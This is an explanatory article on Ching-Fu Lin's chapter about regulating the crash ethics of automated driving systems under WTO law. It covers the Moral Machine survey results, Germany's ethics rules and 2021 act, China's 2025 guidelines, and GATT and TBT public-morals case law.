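# Ching-Fu Lin on regulating automated driving systems: public morals and trade secrets

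## What does Lin's chapter argue, and what background does it assume?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving for at least part of a trip. Sometimes a crash will be unavoidable, and what the car does then depends on choices its makers made when they wrote the software and chose its training data. Lawyers and philosophers call this part of the design the crash algorithm. They often discuss it through the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 essay by Philippa Foot. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A carmaker may have to make a similar choice in advance, such as whether the people inside the car count for more than the people on the street.

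When automated cars are exported, engineers in one country can end up deciding who bears the risk in a fatal accident in another, where most people may think they chose wrongly. In *Public Morals, Trade Secrets, and the Dilemma of Regulating Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Ching-Fu Lin, a legal scholar in Taiwan, asks whether World Trade Organization (WTO) law would allow the importing country's government to keep such a car out, and whether the government could demand the software to check how the car would behave.

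Cambridge University Press published Lin's chapter in October 2021 as chapter 12 of *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law*, an open-access volume that Lin edited with Shin-yi Peng, a colleague at National Tsing Hua University, and Thomas Streinz of New York University. Most of the contributors had met at a conference in Taipei in the autumn of 2019. Lin trained in chemical engineering as well as law and has a doctorate in law from Harvard. He has been a full professor at National Tsing Hua since August 2022 and has directed its Institute of Law for Science and Technology since February 2025, according to his profile at ACWH, a research centre for trade and health law in Taiwan.

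A car can apply foreign moral values even if nobody intends it to. Lin points out that its system may have learned from data gathered in another society, or may reflect the preferences of its programmers. Liability law can have a similar effect. Liu and Lin (2020) repeat an example from the legal scholar Bryan Casey in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Trade Governance*, the article from which much of the chapter grew. A firm that must pay for every death its cars cause, whether or not it was at fault, saves money by designing a car to kill one person rather than five. The firm may then sell the same design in countries whose courts and citizens judge that choice differently.

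### Why "automated driving systems"

Lin takes his terms from SAE International, an engineering body whose standards the car industry and many regulators follow. The edition he uses, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), sorts driving automation into six levels by how much of the "dynamic driving task" the system performs and under what conditions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes this task as including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the vehicle and the road, and deciding when to change lanes, turn or signal.

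| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings | A blind-spot alert |
| 1 | The person drives; the system either steers or controls speed | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | The person drives and must watch the road; the system steers and controls speed | The same cruise control, combined with lane-centring |
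| 3 | The system drives in some conditions; the person must take over on request | A motorway traffic-jam system that lets the driver look away |
| 4 | The system drives in some conditions and needs no one to take over | A driverless taxi that serves one city |
| 5 | The system drives wherever and whenever a human driver could | A car that needs no driver on any ordinary road |

The important line for Lin is between Levels 2 and 3, because an ADS is a system at Level 3, 4 or 5. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, gives the test as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Liu and Lin had blurred this line in 2020 by writing that Level 3 needs constant human supervision. In SAE's older wording, reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, the Level 3 driver only has to respond when the system requests help. The error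 matters for the ethics because a driver who is supposed to be watching can at least try to choose how to crash, while one who is allowed to look away will often have no time to choose.

SAE revised its standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in April 2021, but Lin's use of "ADS" is still consistent with it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) still applies the term to Levels 3 to 5, and it counts the ability to avoid a crash or reduce its severity as part of what an ADS does. The crash algorithm is therefore part of the system that Lin wants to regulate.

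Lin avoids the term "autonomous vehicle" because in robotics an autonomous system decides and acts independently and self-sufficiently, while some of these cars rely on outside communication for important functions. State laws also use the word inconsistently, applying it to Level 5 alone, to Levels 3 and 4, or to every level of automation. Lin thinks this loose language misleads buyers and leads to poorly targeted regulation. SAE has similar concerns, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). It prefers to describe the task as automated rather than the vehicle, since a car may have a driving feature that nobody has switched on. It also avoids "self-driving" because people apply the term to systems with very different abilities.

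Lin does not quite keep to his own rule. He suggests that a Level 5 car works by itself while cars at Levels 3 and 4 may depend on outside connections, but the SAE levels are not defined by connectivity. His main example is about "fully autonomous vehicles", which seems to mean Level 5 only. The argument does not depend on that restriction, because a Level 4 taxi with no one at the wheel raises the same problem.

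### The WTO and its three agreements

The WTO, founded in 1995, administers treaties in which more than 160 members accept limits on how they may restrict one another's trade. Only governments can bring a complaint, so a carmaker shut out by a foreign rule has to persuade its own government to act. A panel hears the case, and the losing side could traditionally appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. In 2020, Liu and Lin described that body as paralysed because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members. The appeal rulings Lin relies on all predate that paralysis.

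Three of the treaties matter to him:

- The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governs trade in goods, and in particular stops members from discriminating against imports.
- The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) governs the rules that members set for products, so that these do not hamper trade more than they need to.
- The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets a minimum of protection for intellectual property, which includes trade secrets.

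The treaties apply side by side, and a rule on imported cars that survives under GATT can still fall foul of the TBT Agreement.

Lin mentions a fourth treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), only in passing. He concedes in a footnote that most driving systems are neither plainly goods nor plainly services, then leaves services out because his subject is product rules. That is a reasonable way to keep the chapter short, but it leaves out rules that could matter for driverless taxi companies, which sell rides and may never offer their cars for sale. As Peng and colleagues explain in their introduction to the book, governments kept more control over services than over goods, because they open service markets through lists of specific commitments. A state that never opened its taxi market might be able to turn away all foreign robotaxi operators without invoking public morals.

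### From a moral rule to a dilemma

Lin acknowledges that driving systems raise many other legal problems, including liability, cybersecurity, data flows and road infrastructure. He focuses on ethics because he considers it the most controversial, and he insists that it is not a futuristic concern. His case rests on two observations. The Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey, had found that moral preferences about crashes vary between cultures. When Lin wrote, he also knew of no government initiative aimed specifically at the ethics of these systems, apart from a set of non-binding ethical rules in Germany. He expected some governments to intervene in different ways.

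To show what might follow, Lin imagines China requiring cars to choose what to do in an unavoidable crash based on the pedestrians' social status, or even their social credit scores, which are official ratings of how people behave. Cars that did not comply could not enter the market. Lin cites no actual plan for such a rule. The case is deliberately hard because many readers will find the rule repugnant, but the law would still have to deal with it.

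He then discusses three challenges, which he labels substance, form and manner. The labels fit loosely, but the order is clear enough, since each challenge arises only if the state overcomes the previous one.

Lin begins with the moral rule itself. A ban on cars whose crash algorithms violate it could breach the GATT rules against discrimination. But GATT has an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, and WTO adjudicators have let members define their morals largely for themselves. Lin concludes that members "appear to enjoy ample leeway" here. He is less sure whether such a rule would meet the further conditions in the TBT Agreement.

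The state also needs to check that makers follow a rule, so it may want their source code and training data, which firms in this business usually keep as trade secrets. TRIPS obliges members to protect such secrets, and no WTO case has settled when a government may force their disclosure for a regulatory purpose. Some newer trade agreements go further and bar governments from demanding source code. Lin thinks a narrow demand would be more likely to be allowed than a sweeping one. The firms that program the ethical decisions would show the essential material to an expert committee, and the state would forbid officials to pass it on.

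Even if the state gets the code, it may not learn what it wanted to know, because a system built on machine learning can reach decisions that even its programmers cannot explain. An order to disclose can open the black box created by legal secrecy, but not this technical one. This also makes the order harder to defend under trade law, because a state that relies on the public-morals exception has to show that its measure is necessary, and the regulator may learn very little from the code.

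A state has wide freedom to write its morals into the rules for cars, but checking compliance poses a dilemma. If the state does not examine how the cars work, it has to take the makers' word that they comply. If it does, it must force the makers to disclose trade secrets, at some legal risk, and may still learn nothing useful. Lin never sets the two options side by side like this, but he writes that the challenges "may well translate into a regulatory dilemma". He ends by calling for a new way of thinking about the form and content of such regulation, but does not describe one.

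Lin's argument contains a tension that he does not address. Early in the chapter he says that engineers fix the decision in an unavoidable crash in advance, when they write the algorithms and build them into the car. Later he says that the decisions of learned systems emerge in ways no one can adequately explain. Both claims can be true, but of different designs. If engineers write a rule by hand, such as "brake and stay in lane", an inspector can find it in the code, and disclosure works. If the car's response comes out of training, the inspector may find no readable rule, but then it is also unclear how a maker could obey a rule about pedestrians' status. How serious the dilemma is depends on how much of the crash response engineers write by hand, which Lin does not discuss.

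### What the chapter took from the 2020 article

Lin had already tried out the public-morals half of this argument in a *Harvard International Law Journal* article with Han-Wei Liu, then at Monash University. Liu and Lin covered four areas in which AI might unsettle trade law. They asked whether a robot lawyer is a good or a service, what happens when states put their morals into driving systems, who owns the copyright in computer-generated works, and whether the WTO could use AI to help decide its own disputes. In their driving example, which was milder than Lin's later one, China would make carmakers redesign their algorithms to save the elderly rather than the young. Liu and Lin doubted that a lighter measure, such as compulsory insurance or a label for cars that protect older pedestrians, could achieve the same goal, noting that insurance does not make up for a lost life.

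Liu and Lin argued that trade law should defer more to local values and avoid strong harmonization, that is, pressing countries towards a single set of rules. The TBT Agreement requires members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and private or semi-private bodies write many of those standards. Liu and Lin worried that a voluntary standard can therefore become an obligation for countries whose values it does not reflect. They wanted cooperation between regulators to be loose and experimental, like the Global Financial Innovation Network, which like-minded countries launched in January 2019 to work together on new financial technology. They also called for a more flexible WTO, perhaps with a task force on AI and trade, and warned that technology may develop faster than any rules and that the states with the best data may dominate those rules.

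Deference could leave a carmaker facing rules that no single design satisfies. In their article, Liu and Lin ask whether, if China may insist on its own morals, the European Union may ban Chinese-made cars that decide by social credit. Their own principle seems to allow such a ban. In the chapter a year later, Lin reversed the example, with China demanding that foreign cars use social credit.

The trade-secret problem was new in 2021. The earlier article had discussed TRIPS only in relation to copyright, and the black box only as a concern about the WTO's own use of AI in settling disputes. Lin, Liu and Yu-Jie Chen had discussed algorithmic opacity in a 2019 article about *State v. Loomis*, an American case on the use of a risk-scoring program in criminal sentencing. Lin's chapter extends the distinction between legal and technical opacity to cars and connects it to the question of whether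 a trade restriction is necessary.

His doubts about harmonization carried over as well. He calls a global consensus on ethical decision-making implausible, "if not impossible", and so expects no international standard on crash ethics soon. Neha Mishra, who wrote the next chapter, disagrees. She thinks that shared norms on data ethics could grow across borders and that the WTO could help. Peng and colleagues, Lin among them, compare the two views in their introduction and describe his as the more sceptical.

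## Do countries disagree about how a car should crash, and have they made it law?

The trade conflict Lin describes requires societies to disagree about whom a car should spare, and governments to turn those disagreements into rules for the cars they admit. His evidence for the disagreement comes mainly from one online experiment, and he gets one of its best-known results wrong. The rules have partly come about, because some governments have written ethical principles for crashes into law or official guidance, though not in the form he imagined.

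### What the Moral Machine measured

Philippa Foot devised her trolley case for an essay on abortion and the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen. Philosophers now often use the case to contrast two views. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences and would usually divert the trolley, since one death is better than five. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good, and they may refuse to kill someone who was in no danger. Unlike a bystander deciding whether to divert the trolley, a carmaker has time to think, does not know who the victims will be, and makes a choice that applies to every car it sells.

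In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put cases like this to the public on a website they opened in June 2016. Users see a car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and users click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has up to five members, drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages.

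The site varied nine things:

- whether the victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Because the site mixed these factors at random, the researchers could estimate each factor's effect, averaged over all the others, as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of saving the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of saving the older group, which means users saved the younger group roughly three times out of four. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users showed weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people, and only a slight preference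 for pedestrians over passengers.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, which fell into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and some places with French influence. Respondents in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives, while those in more collectivistic countries cared less about saving the young.

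### Lin's mistake about East Asia

East Asian respondents, including the Chinese and the Japanese, would on average rather save young people than old ones, although Lin's *Public Morals, Trade Secrets, and the Dilemma of Regulating Automated Driving Systems* states the opposite. Awad and colleagues report that the preference for the young is "much less pronounced" in the Eastern cluster, which means it is weaker there but not reversed. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), a study of how language models would make choices for robots, confirms this by reanalysing the experiment's open data. In all 130 countries, respondents on average favoured the young over the old, the many over the few, and people of higher status over people of lower status.

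The mistake may come from the way the researchers compared countries. Before grouping them, they converted each country's preferences into scores relative to the average. A country whose preference for the young is weaker than average gets a negative score, which a reader can easily take for a preference for the old.

The project's website uses another relative scale, on which 0 marks the country with the weakest preference and 1 the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* gives these scores for four countries:

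| Preference for sparing | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's zero in the first row means that Japanese respondents had the weakest preference for saving the larger group. The underlying difference in probability was still 0.374, so they usually saved it.

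Lin's argument still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. East Asians and Americans both lean towards sparing the young, so a car that spares a child over a pensioner would offend neither majority. If East Asians instead wanted cars to spare the old, no single design could satisfy both. Disagreement returns when two principles conflict, for instance when the car must hit either one child or two pensioners, because countries differ on how much weight to give age against numbers. But a regulator would find it much harder to write such a weighting into a rule than to write "spare the old".

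In Lin's example, China requires cars to choose by social status, but the last row of the table shows that Chinese respondents gave status somewhat less weight than Americans did. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing high-status characters was weaker in the Eastern cluster generally, and stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A Chinese government that wanted such a rule could not cite this experiment as evidence that its public was unusual in wanting it.

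The respondents chose themselves, so a government that wanted to prove what its citizens believe would need a better sample. According to the supplement that Awad and colleagues published, about 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers argue that this group resembles likely early adopters of the technology, and they are somewhat reassured that the clusters match known cultural groupings. They still warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive.

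### When people may choose equality

The experiment also gave people no option to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding one. They recruited 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations. Some participants had to say which of two groups a car should kill, and their answers closely matched those of the Moral Machine. The others could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally, and most of them did. For example, 87.7% of those forced to choose would save women over men, but 97.9% of those given the third option preferred to treat men and women equally.

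Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the wording made equality too attractive because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had foreseen this objection and run a second study in which the third option was to decide "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it, 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status. But the wording did matter, since support for equality on half of the questions was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

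The reply also contains unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the sliders still showed preferences for saving more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. The dilemmas and sliders gave clearly different results only for status, where users who had favoured executives in the dilemmas set the slider to the middle. This shift is more striking because the site set each slider's starting position from the user's earlier choices, which should have pulled the answers towards those choices.

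The two teams still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users wanted to favour the young. Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and the reply does not break the slider results down by country, so neither shows whether the wish for equality is as strong in East Asia. Both teams found that people reject ranking by social status, the trait in Lin's example, when given the option.

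### Are these the right cases to regulate?

Many critics think the Moral Machine's dilemmas have little to do with driving. The car in them knows for certain who is a doctor and who will die, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic. They also concede that nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur, partly because drivers who die in crashes cannot report having faced one. In China, Li Dashan argues in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* that a car needs to follow traffic law and drive expertly, and that adding a theory such as utilitarianism would make it drive worse.

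Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, reply to Li that moral algorithms are necessary to reduce the harm from accidents and to make clear who is responsible for them. They want the government to require one standard for the whole industry. Lin predicted this kind of intervention, although Luo and Mei leave the standard's content to public debate. Awad and colleagues answer the point about rarity by saying that a society needs to agree on a rule in advance, however seldom it applies. This is true only if the car can carry out the rule, and it can't rank an executive against a homeless person if it can't reliably tell them apart.

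A better reply is that ordinary driving also divides risk between people. A car overtaking a cyclist can leave more room by moving closer to an oncoming lorry, which protects the cyclist but puts its own passengers at more risk. Automated cars make small choices like this all day, and across a large fleet these choices will affect who gets hurt. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, note that researchers have been moving from trolley cases towards this "ethics of risk". Regulators could set rules for such choices, and countries might well disagree about how much risk passengers should accept to protect cyclists. But these rules would be quite unlike the one in Lin's example, because the car would only have to recognise a cyclist, and the cyclist's age and standing would be irrelevant.

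Lin reports in a footnote that Bryan Casey, whose example of the cost-saving firm came up earlier, thinks liability costs may shape designs more than ethical principles do. This is plausible where no law specifies how a car should crash. But countries would still differ, because liability law also varies, and Lin suggests that each country's tort system (its law on compensation for injuries) may shape the cars designed for it. Liability can even unintentionally reintroduce a ranking of people. Where courts base damages on lost earnings, a firm that minimises its costs has a reason to spare the high earner. A state that dislikes this result would have to forbid it directly.

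### Germany's rules become law

Germany had already considered such a ban. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry, whose members included former constitutional judges and representatives of religious denominations, issued twenty rules for automated driving. Lin calls them the world's first concrete government initiative on the subject. Four of them bear on crashes:

- Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of all utilitarian considerations.
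- Rule 7 gives human life top priority in an unavoidable crash. The car should accept harm to animals or property if that spares a person.
- Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a genuine dilemma, such as one life against another, or program an answer that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental condition.

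Rules 8 and 9 are compatible, even though Rule 8 expresses doubt that engineers can program these decisions and Rule 9 gives instructions for doing so. Rule 9 only excludes some reasons from consideration, and engineers can follow it without knowing the right answer to every dilemma. It does not specify whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and Awad and colleagues read it as leaving that possibility open.

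Rule 9 also goes against the strong preference for sparing children in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no special status must expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. But Germany's commission chose equal treatment, in line with German constitutional case law on human dignity. This weakens the link between Lin's two premises. Even where a survey finds a clear moral preference, the state may write the opposite into its rules, because officials also answer to constitutions and courts.

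Lin wrote that it remained to be seen how the commission's rules would translate into legislation. By the time his chapter appeared in October 2021, Germany had largely answered this with its act on autonomous driving, passed that July. The act covers Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas, supervised by a person who can switch the system off remotely. Kriebitz and colleagues quote its passages on crashes, which require the vehicle to have a system for avoiding and reducing accidents. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must choose between risks to different people's lives, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

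So the core of Rules 7 and 9 became binding law, but with less detail than the commission had provided. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act does not define a personal characteristic. Age and gender presumably count, but it is unclear whether crossing on a red light does. This gap matters because Bigman and Gray's participants were also divided over lawfulness. In their second study, 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. It is also unclear whether the act allows a car to consider how many people would be harmed. Kriebitz and colleagues think the act probably follows the German constitutional view that nobody may offset one life against others, and they want the legislature, not the companies, to settle the question.

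### The European Union and China

The European Union followed in August 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain type-approval, the certificate a model needs before sale. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs explaining its purpose, makers must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. They cover people inside and outside the car in the same terms, but do not discuss how a system should choose between victims, which is a matter for the regulation's performance requirements.

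On 23 July 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation that do not resemble Lin's hypothetical. Li Menghan (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, reports that systems must put human life first, inside and outside the vehicle, and look for ways to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. Liu Yin's Chinese news report, *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布*, lists fairness and avoiding bias among the basic principles. Neither report mentions social status or social credit as a reason to spare anyone.

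The Chinese document is much softer than the German act. It offers guidance to developers, whereas Lin imagined a condition for entering the market, and its general call to avoid bias is less exact than the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. Its drafters share Lin's view that technology should fit the society that uses it. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes Gong Ke, a member of the ethics subcommittee that organised the drafting, as saying that development must "fully consider the public's values and ethical concerns". The values the officials wrote down, though, were respect for life and fairness.

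No government appears to have ordered carmakers to rank people by age, status or any other personal trait. Germany forbids such ranking, and China's guidance leans against it. A ban is also easy for exporters to follow. As Bigman and Gray observe, a car can treat people equally by ignoring their personal features or failing to detect them, so the same design could comply in every country that adopts such a ban.

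Any conflict between China and Germany is more likely to be over whether the number of people at risk should determine whom a car hits. China's instruction to minimise harm to people could favour swerving into one person to save three, but a German court might hold that this unlawfully trades one life for others.

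## Would WTO law let a state keep out cars that do not follow its morals?

Suppose China adopts Lin's hypothetical rule that cars must rank pedestrians by social status or credit score. A German carmaker's system ignores such traits, as German law requires, so the company can no longer sell its cars in China. The European Union, which brings WTO cases for its member states, files a complaint.

Liu and Lin's milder rule, that cars spare the old before the young, would go through the same legal steps but do better at some and worse at others.

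### Are the two cars "like products"?

GATT has two main rules against discrimination. Article I, on most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a member to give every other member's products the best treatment it gives to like products from any country. Article III, on national treatment, requires it to treat imports no worse than like domestic products. Both rules apply only to like products, so China could begin by arguing that a car that ranks pedestrians is a different product from one that does not.

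In EC–Asbestos (2001), a Canadian complaint about France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body judged whether products were alike by how closely they competed. It looked at their physical properties, uses and tariff category, and at consumers' tastes. Asbestos and its substitutes had overlapping uses, but asbestos causes cancer, which could matter to buyers, and Canada had not proved that the products were alike. In US–Clove Cigarettes (2012), the Appellate Body added that a regulator's concerns count only if they are reflected in how the products compete. The United States had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but still allowed menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. The Appellate Body found the two alike.

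Liu and Lin infer that Chinese consumers' moral views would influence whether "youth-friendly" and "aged-friendly" cars are like products. They are right about the law, but those views would have to change what people buy, which seems unlikely. Buyers usually ride in the car, and the rule decides which pedestrian it hits in a crash they do not expect to have. They would probably care much more about a rule that sacrificed passengers. Cars that differ only in how they rank pedestrians are therefore probably like products.

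The EU would also have to show that the rule makes it harder for imports to compete. It might succeed if Chinese makers had easier access to the credit scores, or if foreign makers had to build a special version for China. Article I would matter too if some other country's cars already complied. In EC–Seal Products (2014), where Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on seal products, the Appellate Body held that such an effect is enough to breach either article, even if the regulator had a good reason, which becomes relevant only under the exceptions.

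Lin also points out that a state that controls how engineers write code and train a system is regulating production methods, and WTO lawyers have argued for decades about whether states may do this. In the classic example, from the early 1990s, GATT panels ruled against American bans on tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, partly because the tuna itself was no different from other tuna. The Appellate Body was more open to such conditions in US–Shrimp (1998), which concerned the protection of sea turtles, and accepted that Article XX might justify them.

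A crash algorithm stays in the product, unlike a fishing method, so if China regulates what a car does in a crash, it is regulating a characteristic of the car. The dispute about production methods applies only if China also dictates the training data. China would therefore do better not to regulate the data.

### Could China rely on public morals?

Article XX(a) of GATT excuses measures "necessary to protect public morals". The article's opening clause bars a state from applying them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or using them as a disguised restriction on trade.

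Antigua and Barbuda brought the first WTO case to test a public-morals exception in 2003, when it challenged American restrictions on online gambling. The US–Gambling panel defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct" and gave members some scope to define these standards for themselves. That case concerned the exception for services, but the panel in China–Publications, a dispute over Chinese import controls on books and films, used the same definition for goods. In EC–Seal Products, the Appellate Body held that the EU did not have to specify the exact content of its moral standard or respond in the same way to every similar moral concern. Under these rulings, China would not need to show that other countries agree with it, or explain why status should count in a crash but not in a hospital queue.

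China would still need evidence that the moral standard exists. The seal panel examined the ban's text and legislative history for signs of a real moral concern. China's case for the status rule would be weak, since Chinese respondents to the Moral Machine gave status less weight than Americans did and China's own guidance calls for fairness. The age rule has a similar problem, because those respondents leaned towards sparing the young. But a government can also uphold a standard on its people's behalf, and Liu and Lin point to the influence of Confucian norms of hierarchy. China could rely on that tradition, and on its existing laws about respect for the elderly, even if opinion polls did not support the rules.

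The necessity test would be harder to meet. Adjudicators weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. Under the status rule, a car would have to identify a stranger and retrieve their score in the moment before impact. If it cannot do that, the rule contributes very little to the aim. Age is easier to judge, because the car can at least estimate it roughly from a camera image.

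China might reply that admitting cars built on the wrong principle offends public morals, even if the dilemma never arises. The seal case partly supports this argument, because part of the EU's aim was to stop its citizens from taking part in a trade they found cruel. But the seal ban also had the practical effect of reducing demand for seal products.

Adjudicators then compare the measure with less restrictive alternatives, which the complaining state must propose. As Liu and Lin note, the Appellate Body does not count an alternative that is only theoretical or that would place an undue burden on the regulating state. Liu and Lin consider three alternatives to their age rule.

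Compulsory insurance is the weakest option. It pays the victim's family after the crash, but gives the carmaker no reason to change whom the car hits unless the premium depends on the car's design.

Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even without fault, affects car design. But where damages depend on lost earnings, it gives firms an incentive to protect high earners over pensioners. This works against the age rule but supports the status rule, so the EU could argue that liability already gives China much of what it wants. China could answer that income is a poor substitute for a credit score, and that a rich firm could simply pay the damages.

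The third alternative is a label such as "Certified Elderly-Pedestrian-Friendly". Liu and Lin ask who would decide which cars deserve it. A label also informs the buyer rather than the pedestrian, who bears the risk. In the seal dispute, Canada and Norway proposed admitting products from hunts that certifiers had found humane. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this alternative was not reasonably available, partly because hunts are hard to monitor.

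So China could probably rebut all three alternatives to the age rule, but might struggle to rebut strict liability as an alternative to the status rule. It could also reduce the burden on trade by letting carmakers comply through a software setting for Chinese roads, without redesigning the car. This would help only if engineers could change the crash response separately from the rest of the system.

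### How much leeway have states had in practice?

Lin's conclusion that states have "ample leeway" fits the moral aims they choose better than the measures they use to pursue them. States have invoked public morals as a defence in at least six WTO disputes. The adjudicators in these disputes never rejected the moral aim, but the defence never fully succeeded.

| Dispute | Measure and moral aim | Why the defence failed |
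|---|---|---|
| US–Gambling (2005) | The United States restricted online betting to prevent crime and protect vulnerable people | American law appeared to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races |
| China–Publications (2009) | China let only certain state-owned firms import books and films, to keep out harmful content | The government could have checked the content itself |
| EC–Seal Products (2014) | The EU banned seal products out of concern for animal welfare | The EU applied an exception for Inuit hunts unfairly |
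| Colombia–Textiles (2016) | Colombia put extra tariffs on cheap clothes and shoes to fight money laundering | Colombia did not show how much the tariffs would help |
| Brazil–Taxation (2017) | Brazil gave tax breaks to local makers of digital television equipment, to widen access to technology | Brazil did not show that it needed to discriminate |
| US–Tariff Measures (2020) | The United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in response to technology theft | The United States did not explain how the tariffs protected morals |

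US–Tariff Measures stretched the exception furthest. In 2018 the United States imposed extra duties on Chinese goods worth more than $200 billion a year. It argued that theft and unfair pressure on firms to hand over technology violated American standards of right and wrong. The panel accepted that such standards could in concept be public morals, but found that the United States had not adequately explained how taxing the chosen products would protect them.

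Lin's chapter does not discuss this ruling, although the panel issued it in September 2020, a year before the book appeared. The ruling supports his view that almost any sincere moral aim can qualify. It is also less of a problem for a rule on cars than for a tariff, because China would be excluding the product it objects to. The gambling and seal cases are a bigger problem, because both defences failed under the opening clause over special treatment for some producers. China would run the same risk if it excused its own robotaxi companies from the rule.

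A government that loses a case may also be able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, and its last member left in November 2020. The United States was still blocking new appointments in 2025. It appealed the tariff ruling in October 2020, and because there is nobody to hear the appeal, the ruling has no binding force.

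China could not so easily do this to the EU. Both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members have agreed since 2020 to send appeals to arbitrators instead. In July 2025, arbitrators used the arrangement to decide an EU complaint against China about patent litigation. The German carmaker could therefore expect a final ruling, but an American competitor might not get one because the United States has not joined.

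### What does the TBT Agreement add?

The rule would also have to satisfy the TBT Agreement, which governs technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods. A rule on what a car does in a crash fits that definition. Liu and Lin note that a rule on production methods counts only if it is connected closely enough to the product's characteristics. A rule on the data used to train the crash response would probably meet this condition.

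In *Public Morals, Trade Secrets, and the Dilemma of Regulating Automated Driving Systems*, Lin writes that Article 2.2 of this agreement contains a clause similar to the GATT clause on morals. A page later, he writes that the agreement lacks a public-morals exception. The treaty's wording reconciles the two statements. Under Article 2.2, technical regulations must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a "legitimate objective", and the examples given include national security, health and safety, and the environment. Morals are not listed, but the words "inter alia" before the list mean that it is not exhaustive.

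The seal panel accepted public morals as a legitimate objective on this basis. The Appellate Body later set aside the panel's findings under the TBT Agreement because the panel's reasons for treating the ban as a technical regulation were wrong. It did not say that morals fall outside Article 2.2. A state can therefore pursue a moral aim under that article, but the agreement has no general exception to excuse a breach of its other articles.

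The missing exception matters for Article 2.1, which repeats the duties of national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment. The Appellate Body has made up for it by reading some flexibility into those duties. Under US–Clove Cigarettes, a rule may put imports at a disadvantage if the disadvantage results entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction that the state applies even-handedly. The American ban on clove cigarettes failed this test because it exempted menthol cigarettes, which also attract young smokers. China would again have to hold its own firms to the same standard.

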